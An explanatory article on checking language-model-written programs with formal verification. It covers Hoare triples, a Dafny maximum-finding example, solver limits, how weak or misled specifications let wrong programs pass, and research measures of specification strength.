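# Checking LLM-written programs with formal verification, and why weak specifications miss errors

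## What a program verifier proves and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must do. The specification is distinct from the requirement, which is the user's plain-language description of what the program should do. A program verifier tries to prove automatically that the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers. Researchers have worked on formal verification since the 1960s. It is newly useful for checking code written by language models, because that code usually looks right but is sometimes wrong, and a proof covers inputs that a reviewer or a set of tests can easily miss.

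### Hoare triples and contracts

The notation behind most verifiers comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. His 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules for deducing a program's properties from its text alone. Textbooks now write its central formula, the Hoare triple, as {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. The precondition P states what the program may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition Q states what must then be true of the result. Together they form a contract in which whoever calls the program must make the precondition true and may then rely on the postcondition.

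A Hoare triple applies only to runs in which C finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y from a remainder r and counting the subtractions in q. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the loop never stops, but the triple still holds. Many later tools add a separate proof that the program terminates.

Hoare gave one rule for each construct of a small language. For an assignment x := f, whatever should be true of x afterwards must be true of f beforehand, so x > 5 holds after x := y + 1 only if y + 1 > 5 held before. For two statements in sequence, the postcondition of the first serves as the precondition of the second. Loops are harder because we don't know in advance how many times they will run. The loop rule uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass through the loop body.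 Proving that a single pass preserves the invariant covers any number of passes. When the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop's test is false, and together these must imply the postcondition.

### A worked example: the largest number in a list

The program below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It returns the largest number in a list (an array, in Dafny). Dafny's introductory guide includes almost the same exercise.

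```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
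  }
}
```

The keyword `requires` marks a precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". The precondition rules out the empty list, which has no largest number. One postcondition is that no element exceeds the result `m`, and the other is that `m` occurs in the list. Without the latter, a program could return a number larger than anything in the list and still pass.

The verifier checks this code without running it. It generates logical formulas that, if true, guarantee the contract. At the start of the loop, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the invariants reduce to the trivial conditions that a[0] ≤ a[0] and that a[0] is among the elements examined so far. The bound 1 ≤ a.Length follows from the precondition.

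For a pass through the loop body, the verifier assumes the invariants and the loop test i < a.Length, and must show that the invariants hold again once i has grown by one. The if-statement creates two cases. Where a[i] > m, the program stores a[i] as the new m, and the main formula to prove is:

(∀k: 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≤ m) ∧ a[i] > m ⇒ (∀k: 0 ≤ k < i + 1 ⇒ a[k] ≤ a[i])

This holds because every earlier element is at most the old m, which is smaller than a[i], and the only new element is a[i] itself. If a[i] ≤ m, m stays the same and the new element does not exceed it.

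When the loop ends, its test has failed, so i ≥ a.Length. The invariant gives i ≤ a.Length, so i = a.Length, and substituting that into the other two invariants gives the two postconditions. Dafny also proves that every array access stays within bounds and that the loop terminates. The loop terminates because a.Length − i decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

The verifier uses a separate program, called a solver, to prove assertions. Dafny translates the code and contract into an intermediate language named Boogie, and Boogie uses the solver Z3 to prove each assertion, as *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes. Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make a formula true and has built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays and similar structures. To prove a formula, the verifier gives the solver its negation. If no values can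 satisfy the negation, the original formula holds on every input. If the solver finds such values, they are a candidate counterexample.

Four tools recur in work on verifying code from language models:

- Dafny has contracts and invariants in its own syntax and leaves most of the proving to Z3.
- Verus does a similar job for programs in Rust, a language for systems software.
- Frama-C analyses programs in C, whose authors write the contracts as comments in a dedicated language, ACSL (the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language).
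- Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, in which a person or a language model writes the proof and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step.

### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this can miss. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester draws k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^k. A program with a fault that affects one input in ten thousand will still pass a thousand tests about 90% of the time. Good testers choose edge cases instead of drawing inputs at random, which can work far better than this formula suggests, but only for faults that somebody anticipated. When researchers added more tests to HumanEval, a standard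 set of small programming problems, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed.

A proof has no such sampling error, because it covers every input that the precondition allows, but it is much harder to produce. Tests take little effort and are still useful. In an experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, unit tests alone rejected about 40% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for VeriBench, one of the study's two benchmarks.

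### What a failed proof means

When a verifier fails to prove a program, the code may contain an error, but the specification may be at fault instead. For example, Dafny's guide has a method that returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`, with the postcondition less < x < more. The proof fails because y could be zero or negative. Adding the precondition 0 < y fixes the specification without changing the code.

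A missing invariant has the same visible effect. If the last invariant is removed from the list program above, Dafny rejects the program even though it is correct. After a loop, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false, and these no longer imply that m occurs in the list.

Finally, the solver may stop without an answer or run out of time. No algorithm can decide every formula that a programmer might write, and formulas that multiply variables or make claims about "all" or "some" elements are often hard for solvers. Dafny's documentation on verification gives the example of clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit number, which can never make the number larger. Dafny can prove this when the number stays a pattern of bits throughout, but not when the result has to be converted back into an integer. Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on details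 that don't affect correctness, such as the names of definitions or their order in a file. In Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023), a function that adds two fractions passes under version 3.13.1 of the verifier but fails under version 4, with the code unchanged.

*Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors*, by Christakis, Leino and colleagues, presents a set of tools for telling these cases apart. It demonstrates them on a small program that computes the square of an integer a, calls a method `Max` to get the larger of a and a², and asserts that the result is a². The verifier reports only "assertion violation". A test generator then finds that the program fails for a = 2 because `Max` returns the smaller number, so the error is real. After the programmer corrects `Max`, verification fails again, although the program is now right. Verifiers of this type use only the contract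 of a called method and ignore its body, and the contract of `Max` guaranteed only that the result would be one of the two arguments. Verification succeeds once `Max` has a stronger postcondition.

With generated code, unresolved cases can outnumber resolved ones. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 tasks of Verina, a Lean benchmark with ready-made specifications. For each program that passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong.

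| Outcome for Claude Opus 4.6 on Verina | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 |
| Proved wrong | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 |
| Failed the tests | 10 |
| Did not get through the type checker | 37 |

GPT-5.1 did about as well, with 35 programs proved correct and 101 left open. The researchers accept that most of the open programs are probably right, and they warn against treating every missing proof as a detected error. Anyone who did so would have rejected many good programs. Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the proportions are likely out of date, but the warning still applies.

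### Hallucination in code

Researchers use "hallucination" for several different faults in generated code. Here it means code that runs but does not do what was asked. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar but broader definition that covers any functionally incorrect program, including one that crashes. It attributes about 78% of incorrect programs to logical errors, in which the output is not what the prompt specified. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a broad definition, but separates logic hallucinations from naming hallucinations, such as a reference to an undefined variable or the import of a module that does not exist. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead defines the term by reliance on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements".

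An invented function name is the easier fault to find, because a list of the real names usually exists. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a tool that builds a table of every class, constant and method in the official Android specification and looks up each name that the generated code uses. More general static analysers, which examine code without running it, have a mixed record. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested them on Python code from six models, most of them several generations old. The tools detected between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the set of problems. After inspecting a sample by hand, the researchers judged that such methods could detect at most 48.5% to 77%, partly because some apparent detections had flagged the code for the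 wrong reason.

None of this catches a program that returns the second-largest number in a list when the user wanted the largest, because every name in it exists and every line is legal. A tool can reject that program only if it has a statement of what the result should be, which for a verifier is the specification.

### The two premises

The case for verifying generated code therefore rests on a short argument:

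1. The specification is faithful to the requirement, meaning that it allows exactly the behaviour that the requirement allows.
2. A proof shows that the code meets the specification.

If code meets its specification and the specification matches the user's requirement, the code does what the user asked. The match doesn't have to be exact. Let R be the set of programs that satisfy the requirement and S the set that meet the specification. The proof shows that the code belongs to S, so if S lies inside R, the code also belongs to R. An exact match also requires R to lie inside S, which ensures that the specification doesn't reject any program the user would accept.

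The verifier establishes only the second premise, and only under certain conditions. Hoare noted that a proof applies to a real machine only if the implementation of the language obeys the axioms used in the proof, and that the compiler and the hardware would need their own proofs. Integer arithmetic on a real machine, for example, may not match those axioms. A binary search routine in Java's standard library computed a midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, and for nearly a decade nobody noticed that the sum could exceed the largest integer the machine can store. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a proof about the same formula in Dafny would not reveal the fault unless the programmer had declared bounded integers. The verifier also accepts as fact whatever the programmer marks with the keyword `assume`, and a contradictory postcondition can let it prove a false claim without warning,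 as *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) demonstrates for Dafny's default settings.

The verifier cannot check the first premise. Hoare's 1969 claim depended on the user's intentions being open to rigorous description. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that code can be compared with a specification mechanically because both are formal objects, but no algorithm can guarantee that a formal statement matches a requirement written in ordinary language. A person or a language model has to translate the requirement.

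Suppose the user had asked for the list program to return the largest number, or 0 if the list is empty. The precondition in the contract above excludes empty lists, so the proof would still succeed, but it wouldn't cover a case the user had explicitly requested.

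## Why a weak specification accepts many wrong programs

### Specifications as sets of input-output pairs

For a program that takes an input and returns a result, a specification amounts to the set of all input-output pairs it allows. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a specification in this way. The contract of `Max`, the largest-number program, allows the pair ([4, 9, 2], 9) and excludes ([4, 9, 2], 4). Let R be the set of pairs that the requirement allows and S the set that the specification allows. A faithful specification has S = R.

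A program is also a set of pairs, with one output for each input. It meets the specification if all of its pairs lie in S. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) builds a theory of programming on this idea, treating programs and specifications as the same kind of mathematical object and defining correctness with the subset relation.

A precondition that excludes too many inputs also makes S larger, because the program may return anything for an excluded input, so S contains every pair with that input. For example, the contract of `Max` excludes the empty list. If a user wants 0 for the empty list, the contract still allows the wrong pairs ([], 1), ([], 2) and so on.

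A specification is stronger when the set of pairs it allows is smaller. The condition `true` is the weakest specification, because it allows every pair and every program meets it. The condition `false` is the strongest, but no program can meet it because it allows no pairs. A University of Washington lecture on comparing specifications calls such a specification "so strong as to be useless".

Any program that meets a specification also meets every weaker one. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that verification in Dafny checks that the specification allows the program's behaviour, but not that the specification excludes other behaviour. A successful proof therefore doesn't show whether the specification is too weak.

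### Five ways to miss the requirement

A specification can differ from the requirement in several ways. The examples below use a program that should sort a list into non-decreasing order, so that each item is at least as large as the one before it.

| Kind | How S relates to R | Example for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | S equals R | The output has the same items as the input, in non-decreasing order |
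| Weak | S contains all of R and some wrong pairs | The output is in non-decreasing order |
| Vacuous | S contains every pair | `true` |
| Over-strict | S contains only right pairs, but lacks some of them | The output has the same items as the input, and each is larger than the one before |
| Wrong | S lacks some right pairs and contains some wrong ones | Each item of the output is larger than the one before |
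| Misled | S contains a faulty program's pairs instead of the right ones | The output has the same items in non-increasing order, to match a program that sorts backwards |

A vacuous specification is an extreme case of a weak one. A misled specification is usually also wrong by the table's definition, but its error comes from the code, typically because a model read the faulty program while writing the specification.

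If a specification is too weak, a verifier may certify a wrong program, and if it is too strong, a correct program may fail verification, as Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verus-SpecGym*. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives an example of a specification that is too strong. The task is to return the longest string in a list, and a model tried to specify that the program should return the first one if there is a tie. For the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1. The specification compares every position of the result with every position of a longest string, so it requires, among other things, that 1 ≤ 0, and no program can meet it on this input.

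An over-strict specification can go unnoticed if the user would accept several outputs and the program returns one that the specification allows. The program is then right, because the specification allows no wrong outputs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak, an over-strict and a correct postcondition for the same method in different attempts. The code passed verification every time, and only tests exposed the two faulty postconditions.

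Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, use similar classes and point out that a faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, the specification is probably weak or misled.

Dai and colleagues, like Agarwal and colleagues, call a specification "sound" if it allows no wrong outputs and "complete" if it allows every right one. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps the two terms. To avoid confusion, we call a specification "correct" if it accepts every right output, and "stronger" the more wrong outputs it rejects.

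### Counting the programs that pass

Suppose a program sorts lists of three items, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. There are 3³ = 27 possible inputs. For each one, the program could return any of the same 27 lists, but only one of them is right.

Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in non-decreasing order. Ten lists satisfy this: 111, 112, 113, 122, 123, 133, 222, 223, 233 and 333. For each input, the specification therefore accepts the right output and 9 of the 26 wrong ones.

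A function assigns one of 27 possible outputs to each of the 27 inputs, so there are 27²⁷ possible functions, or about 4.4 × 10³⁸. The full sorting specification allows only one of them, while the weak specification allows 10²⁷.

Although 10²⁷ functions pass, a function drawn at random would pass with probability (10/27)²⁷, or about 2 in 10¹². But programmers and language models don't draw functions at random. A program that sorts the list and then overwrites every item with the smallest always passes, because a list of identical items is in non-decreasing order. It gives a wrong result for 24 of the 27 inputs. For example, it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1].

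A more natural mistake has the same effect. Insertion sort takes each item in turn, shifts any larger items before it one place to the right, and puts the item into the gap. If the programmer forgets to put the item back, [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 3, 3]. Each shift leaves a copy of the larger item behind, so the processed part of the list stays in order. The program gives the right result only for the ten lists that were already in order, but it meets the specification on all 27.

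A real program that contains a mistake often works for the most part, so its output has many of the properties of a correct answer, and a weak specification may check only those properties. Lahiri calls AI-generated code "plausible by construction". The chance that a specification rejects a random function is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch a model's errors. Researchers usually measure a specification's strength instead by making small changes to correct outputs or programs and checking whether it rejects them.

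Counting the functions each specification allows can also be misleading when comparing two specifications. Requiring the output to have the same items as the input, in any order, allows about 1.8 × 10¹³ functions, far fewer than the 10²⁷ that the order condition allows. But the same-items condition accepts a program that returns its input unchanged, which the order condition rejects. Neither specification's set of allowed pairs contains the other's, so neither is stronger in the sense of inclusion.

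Dai and colleagues found a similar problem when they had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications for one task. The task was to return the largest position at which an item is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Only 5 of the specifications were faithful, and the most common version, which appeared 8 times, allowed −1 for every list. Suppose a program searches backwards from the end of the list but stops one position too early. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, counting from 0, but the program misses it and returns −1. The most common specification accepts this wrong answer, even though a search that misses its target usually fails in this way, by returning that it found nothing.

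### The election problem

Dougherty and Mehta's *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) presents FVAPPS, a benchmark of 4,715 programming problems with theorems in Lean, and uses an election puzzle as its example. You want all n voters to vote for you. Voter i will do so if you pay them pᵢ coins, or for free once at least mᵢ others are voting for you. The program must return the smallest number of coins that wins every vote.

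The specification consists of four theorems:

- The result is at least 0.
- The result is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If every mᵢ is 0, the result is 0.
- For a single voter with m = 0 and p = 5, the result is 0.

The following program satisfies all of them:

```
def solve_elections (n : Nat) (voters : List (Nat × Nat)) : Nat := 0
```

A program that ignores the voters and always returns 0 satisfies the specification. Zero meets the lower bound of 0, cannot exceed a sum of nonnegative prices, and is the required answer in both special cases. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a program of this kind with Lean proofs of all four theorems.

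The benchmark's unit tests reject the constant program. *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS*, a set of research notes on the benchmark, lists their expected results as 8, 0 and 7, and the program passes only the test whose answer is 0. In the test with answer 8, the voters have (m, p) equal to (1, 5), (2, 10) and (2, 8). Paying 8 coins for the last voter brings in the first, who needs one other, and then the second, who needs two. In the test with answer 7, the six voters are (2, 6), (2, 3), (2, 8), (2, 7), (4, 4) and (5, 5). Buying the voters who cost 3 and 4 brings in the three others with m = 2, and those five bring in the last.

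Two of the four theorems add no requirement. The theorem that the result is at least 0 is true of every program of this type, because the program returns a natural number, which can never be negative. The single-voter theorem is a special case of the one about every mᵢ being 0. That leaves the upper bound and the case where every mᵢ is 0. In the test whose correct answer is 8, the prices add up to 23, so the theorems allow any result from 0 to 23, and 23 of those 24 results are wrong.

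The theorems are also much easier to prove for the wrong program. In Dougherty and Mehta's trial, a person took ten hours to write a real solution and didn't finish any of the proofs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a function, but failed to prove the upper bound in 100 rounds. For the constant program, proving the upper bound only requires showing that 0 is at most the sum of the prices. Newer models would probably do better with the real solution, but the constant program would still be easier to verify.

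*Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS* suggests that the theorems may never have been meant as complete specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them as Python tests of general properties, then translated them into Lean. Such properties are still useful because a tool can check them on random inputs and reject, for example, a program that returns more than the total price.

The notes also describe a less artificial mistake that the specification allows. In one problem, the program must find the length of the longest string that is not a subsequence of any other string in a list, or return −1 if there is none. A subsequence is what remains after deleting some of the characters. For ["aaa", "aaa", "aa"] the answer is −1, since each string is a subsequence of another. To avoid comparing a string with itself, DeepSeek v3's program skips comparisons between equal strings. It therefore never compares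 the two copies of "aaa", and returns 3. The program still satisfies the theorems, which require only that the result be −1 or at least 0, that it not exceed the longest length, and that a list with one string give that string's length.

### What bounds, types and one-way conditions leave out

A full specification of the election problem needs two claims about the result r:

1. There is a set of voters that costs r coins in total and, once paid, brings in everyone else.
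2. No cheaper set does so.

The upper bound in FVAPPS is much easier to establish, because paying every voter always works, so the smallest cost cannot exceed the sum of the prices. To prove that no cheaper set of voters works, the programmer must show why none of the 2ⁿ possible sets of n voters could do better. A tool that tests this claim needs either the right answer or a search through the alternatives.

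Words such as "first" and "last" cause the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. If the postcondition requires only that the number occur at the returned position, a search for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] may return position 1, 2 or 3, counting from 0, although only position 1 is correct.

A specification that uses a one-way implication often fails to require that the result include all the correct elements. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepts the empty list for any input, because an empty list has no elements that could violate either condition. If the lists have three elements in common,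 the specification allows eight different sets of elements, only one of which is right. Replacing "if x is in the result, then x is in both lists" with "x is in the result if and only if x is in both lists" fixes the specification.

"Same items" is harder to express, because even a two-way condition isn't enough. Each row of the table below adds a condition to those above it, again for lists of three items from 1 to 3. There are 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs.

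| Added condition | Pairs allowed | Functions allowed | A wrong output accepted for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (`true`) | 729 | 4.4 × 10³⁸ | [3, 1, 3] |
| The output is in non-decreasing order | 270 | 10²⁷ | [3, 3, 3] |
| Every output item occurs in the input | 135 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every input item occurs in the output | 45 | 262,144 | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each item occurs equally often in both | 27 | 1 | None |

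The program that overwrites every item with the smallest one still passes after the third row's condition is added. Requiring every input item to occur in the output rejects it, but a program that repeats the wrong item can still pass. To rule that out, the specification must require each item to occur the same number of times in the input and output.

Conditions on the type or range of a result can allow even more wrong programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a language model's specification for a Java method that should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be between A and Z, so a program that turns every lowercase letter into A would pass. For any other input, it either allows any result or excludes the input. The verifier OpenJML accepts the method with this specification, and also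 with the postcondition `true`, which every result satisfies.

Models often write such conditions. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of an assertion that the length of a list is at least 0, which is true of every list. The newsletter article *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* describes the same tendency in specifications of larger systems, where models mostly write "obvious properties". It adds that experts can get models to write more demanding properties, so some of the weakness may come from how people use the models.

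### Whether a full specification just repeats the program

Writing a specification that rules out every wrong result may seem no easier than writing the program. Gabriella Gonzalez makes this objection in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. Her example is an OpenAI document that is supposed to be enough for a coding agent to build a program called Symphony. The document is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program and includes lists of database fields, a formula for the delay between retries, and passages close to code. When Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code, the resulting program had several bugs and failed at a simple task. She argues that making the document precise enough to work reliably would turn it into code.

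The newsletter article *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, while code is one of them. For example, the full specification of sorting allows only one function on the 27 lists, but insertion sort, merge sort and many other programs compute it.

Describing a result is also often easier than computing it. *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) discusses a specification of sorting that requires the output to be an ordered permutation of the input. A computer can run this directly by trying permutations until it finds one in order, but this is very slow. Ten items have 3,628,800 permutations, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A fast sorting program needs a method that the specification doesn't contain. Similarly, the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the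 largest number that divides both, doesn't include Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to compute it.

The election problem has the same structure. A fast program goes through the voters from the largest m to the smallest. Whenever there would be too few votes to bring in the current voters for free, it buys the cheapest voter it has reached but not yet bought. The full specification contains only the two claims about r, not this method. People can write a specification without knowing a method that satisfies it. *You can specify even when you can’t implement* (2024) gives a specification for a program that settles the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

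The objection is right about some tasks, however. MD5 turns a file into a short fingerprint through a fixed series of operations, and Thakur and colleagues note that a full specification of it must describe that exact computation. The same is often true of business rules, such as a table of delivery charges. Meyer and Weber go further and reject any absolute distinction between specifications, which describe what a program does, and code, which describes how. For example, a programmer treats an assignment statement as code, but a compiler writer treats it as a specification.

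If the specification repeats the program, a proof provides less protection. In one problem that Thakur and colleagues examined, the program must decide whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. When they wrote this as a formula that Lean could evaluate, GPT-4o copied the formula into its program, and the proof required little more than expanding the definitions. The formula was right, so the program was too, but if the formula had contained a mistake, the program would have repeated it and the proof would still have succeeded.

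## How the strength of a specification is measured

A successful proof does not show whether a specification is too weak, so researchers test the specification itself. They check whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Passing only one of these checks is easy, since the condition `true` accepts every output and `false` rejects every output.

Most methods use a sample of input-output pairs, because there are usually far too many to check them all. The right pairs typically come from the tests of a programming benchmark, and the wrong ones come from altering right outputs or running faulty programs. A specification counts as correct if it accepts every right pair in the sample, and its strength is the share of wrong outputs or faulty programs that it rejects.

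### Testing postconditions on a model's own mistakes

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, set out formulas for both. They start from a plain-language description, a trusted reference program r and a set T of test inputs. A postcondition is correct on T if

post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T.

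A model may write a good postcondition on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The measure accept@k is the probability that a random choice of k attempts includes at least one correct postcondition. If c of m attempts are correct,

accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, accept@1 is 0.3 and accept@5 is about 0.92. A single correct attempt out of 10 makes accept@10 equal to 1, although a user without tests would not know which attempt it was.

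For strength, let M be a set of mutants, here faulty programs for the same task. Then

strength = |{p ∈ M : post(i, p(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|.

Suppose three faulty versions of a sorting program, called mutants, are run on the input [3, 1, 2]. One loses an item while shifting and returns [3, 3, 3], one sorts backwards and returns [3, 2, 1], and one returns its input unchanged. The condition that the output be in non-decreasing order rejects the last two, so its strength is 2/3. The condition that the output have the same items as the input rejects only [3, 3, 3], so its strength is 1/3. If most of the mutants lost items, the ranking would be reversed, so measured strength depends on the choice of mutants as well as the formula.

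Mutation testing tools usually make mutants by changing an operator or two in a correct program. Endres and colleagues argue that real mistakes often look quite different from the correct program, so they used a language model to generate mutants. They used EvalPlus, which has the 164 Python problems of HumanEval with about 775 tests for each. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept those that failed a test. Some problems had very few failing solutions, so they also asked for 200 solutions with a deliberate error. After they removed programs that failed the same tests as another program, each problem had between 4 and 233 mutants, with a median of 55.

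GPT-4 did best of the three models that wrote postconditions. The researchers asked it to capture either a function's whole behaviour or only one aspect of it.

| What GPT-4 had to capture | Correct at the first attempt | Problems with a correct postcondition in ten attempts | GPT-3.5's natural mistakes rejected | All mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole behaviour | 63% | 144 of 164 | 81% | 85% |
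| One aspect | 77% | 158 of 164 | 40% | 52% |

These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. The paper's summary reports correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems and rejection of up to 81% of buggy programs. These figures come from different rows of the table, so no single way of prompting achieved both. The strength figures are averages over correct postconditions only.

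One of the problems shows the trade-off. A function must replace each space in a text with an underscore, but any run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. When asked to specify one aspect of this behaviour, GPT-4 wrote that the result contains no spaces. This postcondition is correct, but a program that deletes the whole text also satisfies it. When asked to specify the whole behaviour, GPT-4 wrote a much longer postcondition that was wrong.

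The researchers also sorted 900 of the one-aspect postconditions by hand. A postcondition can combine several kinds of condition, and the most common kind was the weakest:

| Kind of condition | Example | Share of postconditions containing it | GPT-3.5's natural mistakes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The result is an integer | 47% | 14% |
| Numerical bound | The result is at least 0 | 31% | 23% |
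| Property of a list or text | The result is longer than the input | 27% | 45% |
| Numerical equality | The first item is twice the input | 18% | 82% |
| Implication | If the text has no "A", the result is false | 13% | 58% |

The measure of correctness depends on good tests. With the original HumanEval tests, which are much less thorough than the EvalPlus tests, 7% of GPT-4's accept@10 results would have been false positives. With the EvalPlus tests, only about 1% of the hand-sorted postconditions were false positives, all for one task whose tests missed negative inputs.

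Measured strength also depends on the mutants used. Deliberate errors were easier to catch than natural ones, so including them raises the score. The postconditions of StarChat, the weakest model, rejected up to 23% of the natural mistakes but up to 36% of all mutants. Because duplicates are removed, a mistake that GPT-3.5 made fifty times counts no more than one it made once. A strength of 81% therefore does not mean that the postcondition would reject 81% of the wrong programs that GPT-3.5 writes. Newer models probably make different mistakes, too.

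A test on real bugs avoids some of these problems. Defects4J is a collection of historical bugs in Java projects, each with the faulty code, the corrected code and tests that distinguish the two. Endres and colleagues counted a bug as caught if some postcondition held in every test on the corrected code and failed in at least one on the faulty code. Postconditions written by GPT-4 and StarChat together caught 64 of 525 bugs, or 12%.

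One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The function's documentation gives the number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition that no line exceeds the width. The faulty code violated this postcondition by adding too much padding to every line after the first.

At best, 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and held for the corrected code. A programmer looking for an unknown bug would not have that code for comparison, and so could not easily tell whether a failed postcondition had exposed a bug or was itself wrong.

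### Asking the verifier to check a test's output

Python and Java assertions can run alongside the program. A Dafny contract may make a claim about all integers, or use variables that exist only for the proof, and a computer cannot always evaluate such a contract by running it. In 2024, Lahiri proposed a method that uses the verifier itself to test the contract:

1. Keep the method's name, inputs and contract, but delete its body.
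2. Write a new body that fixes the inputs to those of a test and returns the test's expected output.
3. Run the verifier. If it succeeds for every test, the specification is correct on the tests.
4. Alter the expected output and run the verifier again. The share of altered outputs for which verification fails is the specification's strength.

As a Hoare triple, for input i, output o and postcondition φ, step 3 checks

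{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}.

Step 4 replaces o with a wrong output o′ and counts how often the triple fails. The method needs neither a reference program nor faulty ones. Lahiri used up to five altered outputs per test. A true-or-false result can only be flipped. For a number, the script adds or subtracts a random amount between 1 and 10, and for a list it drops an item or inserts a random one.

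Take GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which has a one-way implication (`==>`) where it needs `<==>`. One of the tests uses the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5. A simplified version of the Dafny program for an altered output looks like this:

```
method SharedElements(a: array<int>, b: array<int>)
  returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
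  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
{
  assume a[..] == [3, 4, 5, 6];
  assume b[..] == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  r := [4];
}
```

Verification succeeds with the correct output, [4, 5], and fails with [6], because 6 is not in the second list. But it also succeeds with [4] or [5] alone, although each leaves out an element that both lists share.

Although reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", it scores only 0.6, which corresponds to rejecting three altered outputs in five.

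That label comes from a set of 153 Dafny specifications that researchers had classed as wrong, weak or strong. Lahiri's script could check 64 of them. With a few exceptions, the specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it.

Some of the exceptions were errors in the labels. Besides the shared-elements example, Lahiri found at least two specifications labelled strong that were too weak. One, for removing the elements of one list from another, had the same one-way implication. The other, for finding the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that no difference exceed the result. It rejects any output that is too small and accepts any that is too large, so its score depends on how often the script happened to add instead of subtract.

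The method also revealed errors in the tests. Three specifications labelled strong failed on outputs marked as correct because someone had copied the values incorrectly. For example, one test listed the cube of 5 as 25.

This is encouraging, but the sample is small and not random. Most of the other 89 specifications dropped out because the script could not read their Dafny files, and some because Dafny could not prove that a correct specification accepted a right output. One of these specifications counts the true values in a list with a recursive function, which Dafny unfolds only a limited number of times. Another involves prime numbers, and to confirm that 97 is prime, the solver must check every possible divisor up to 96.

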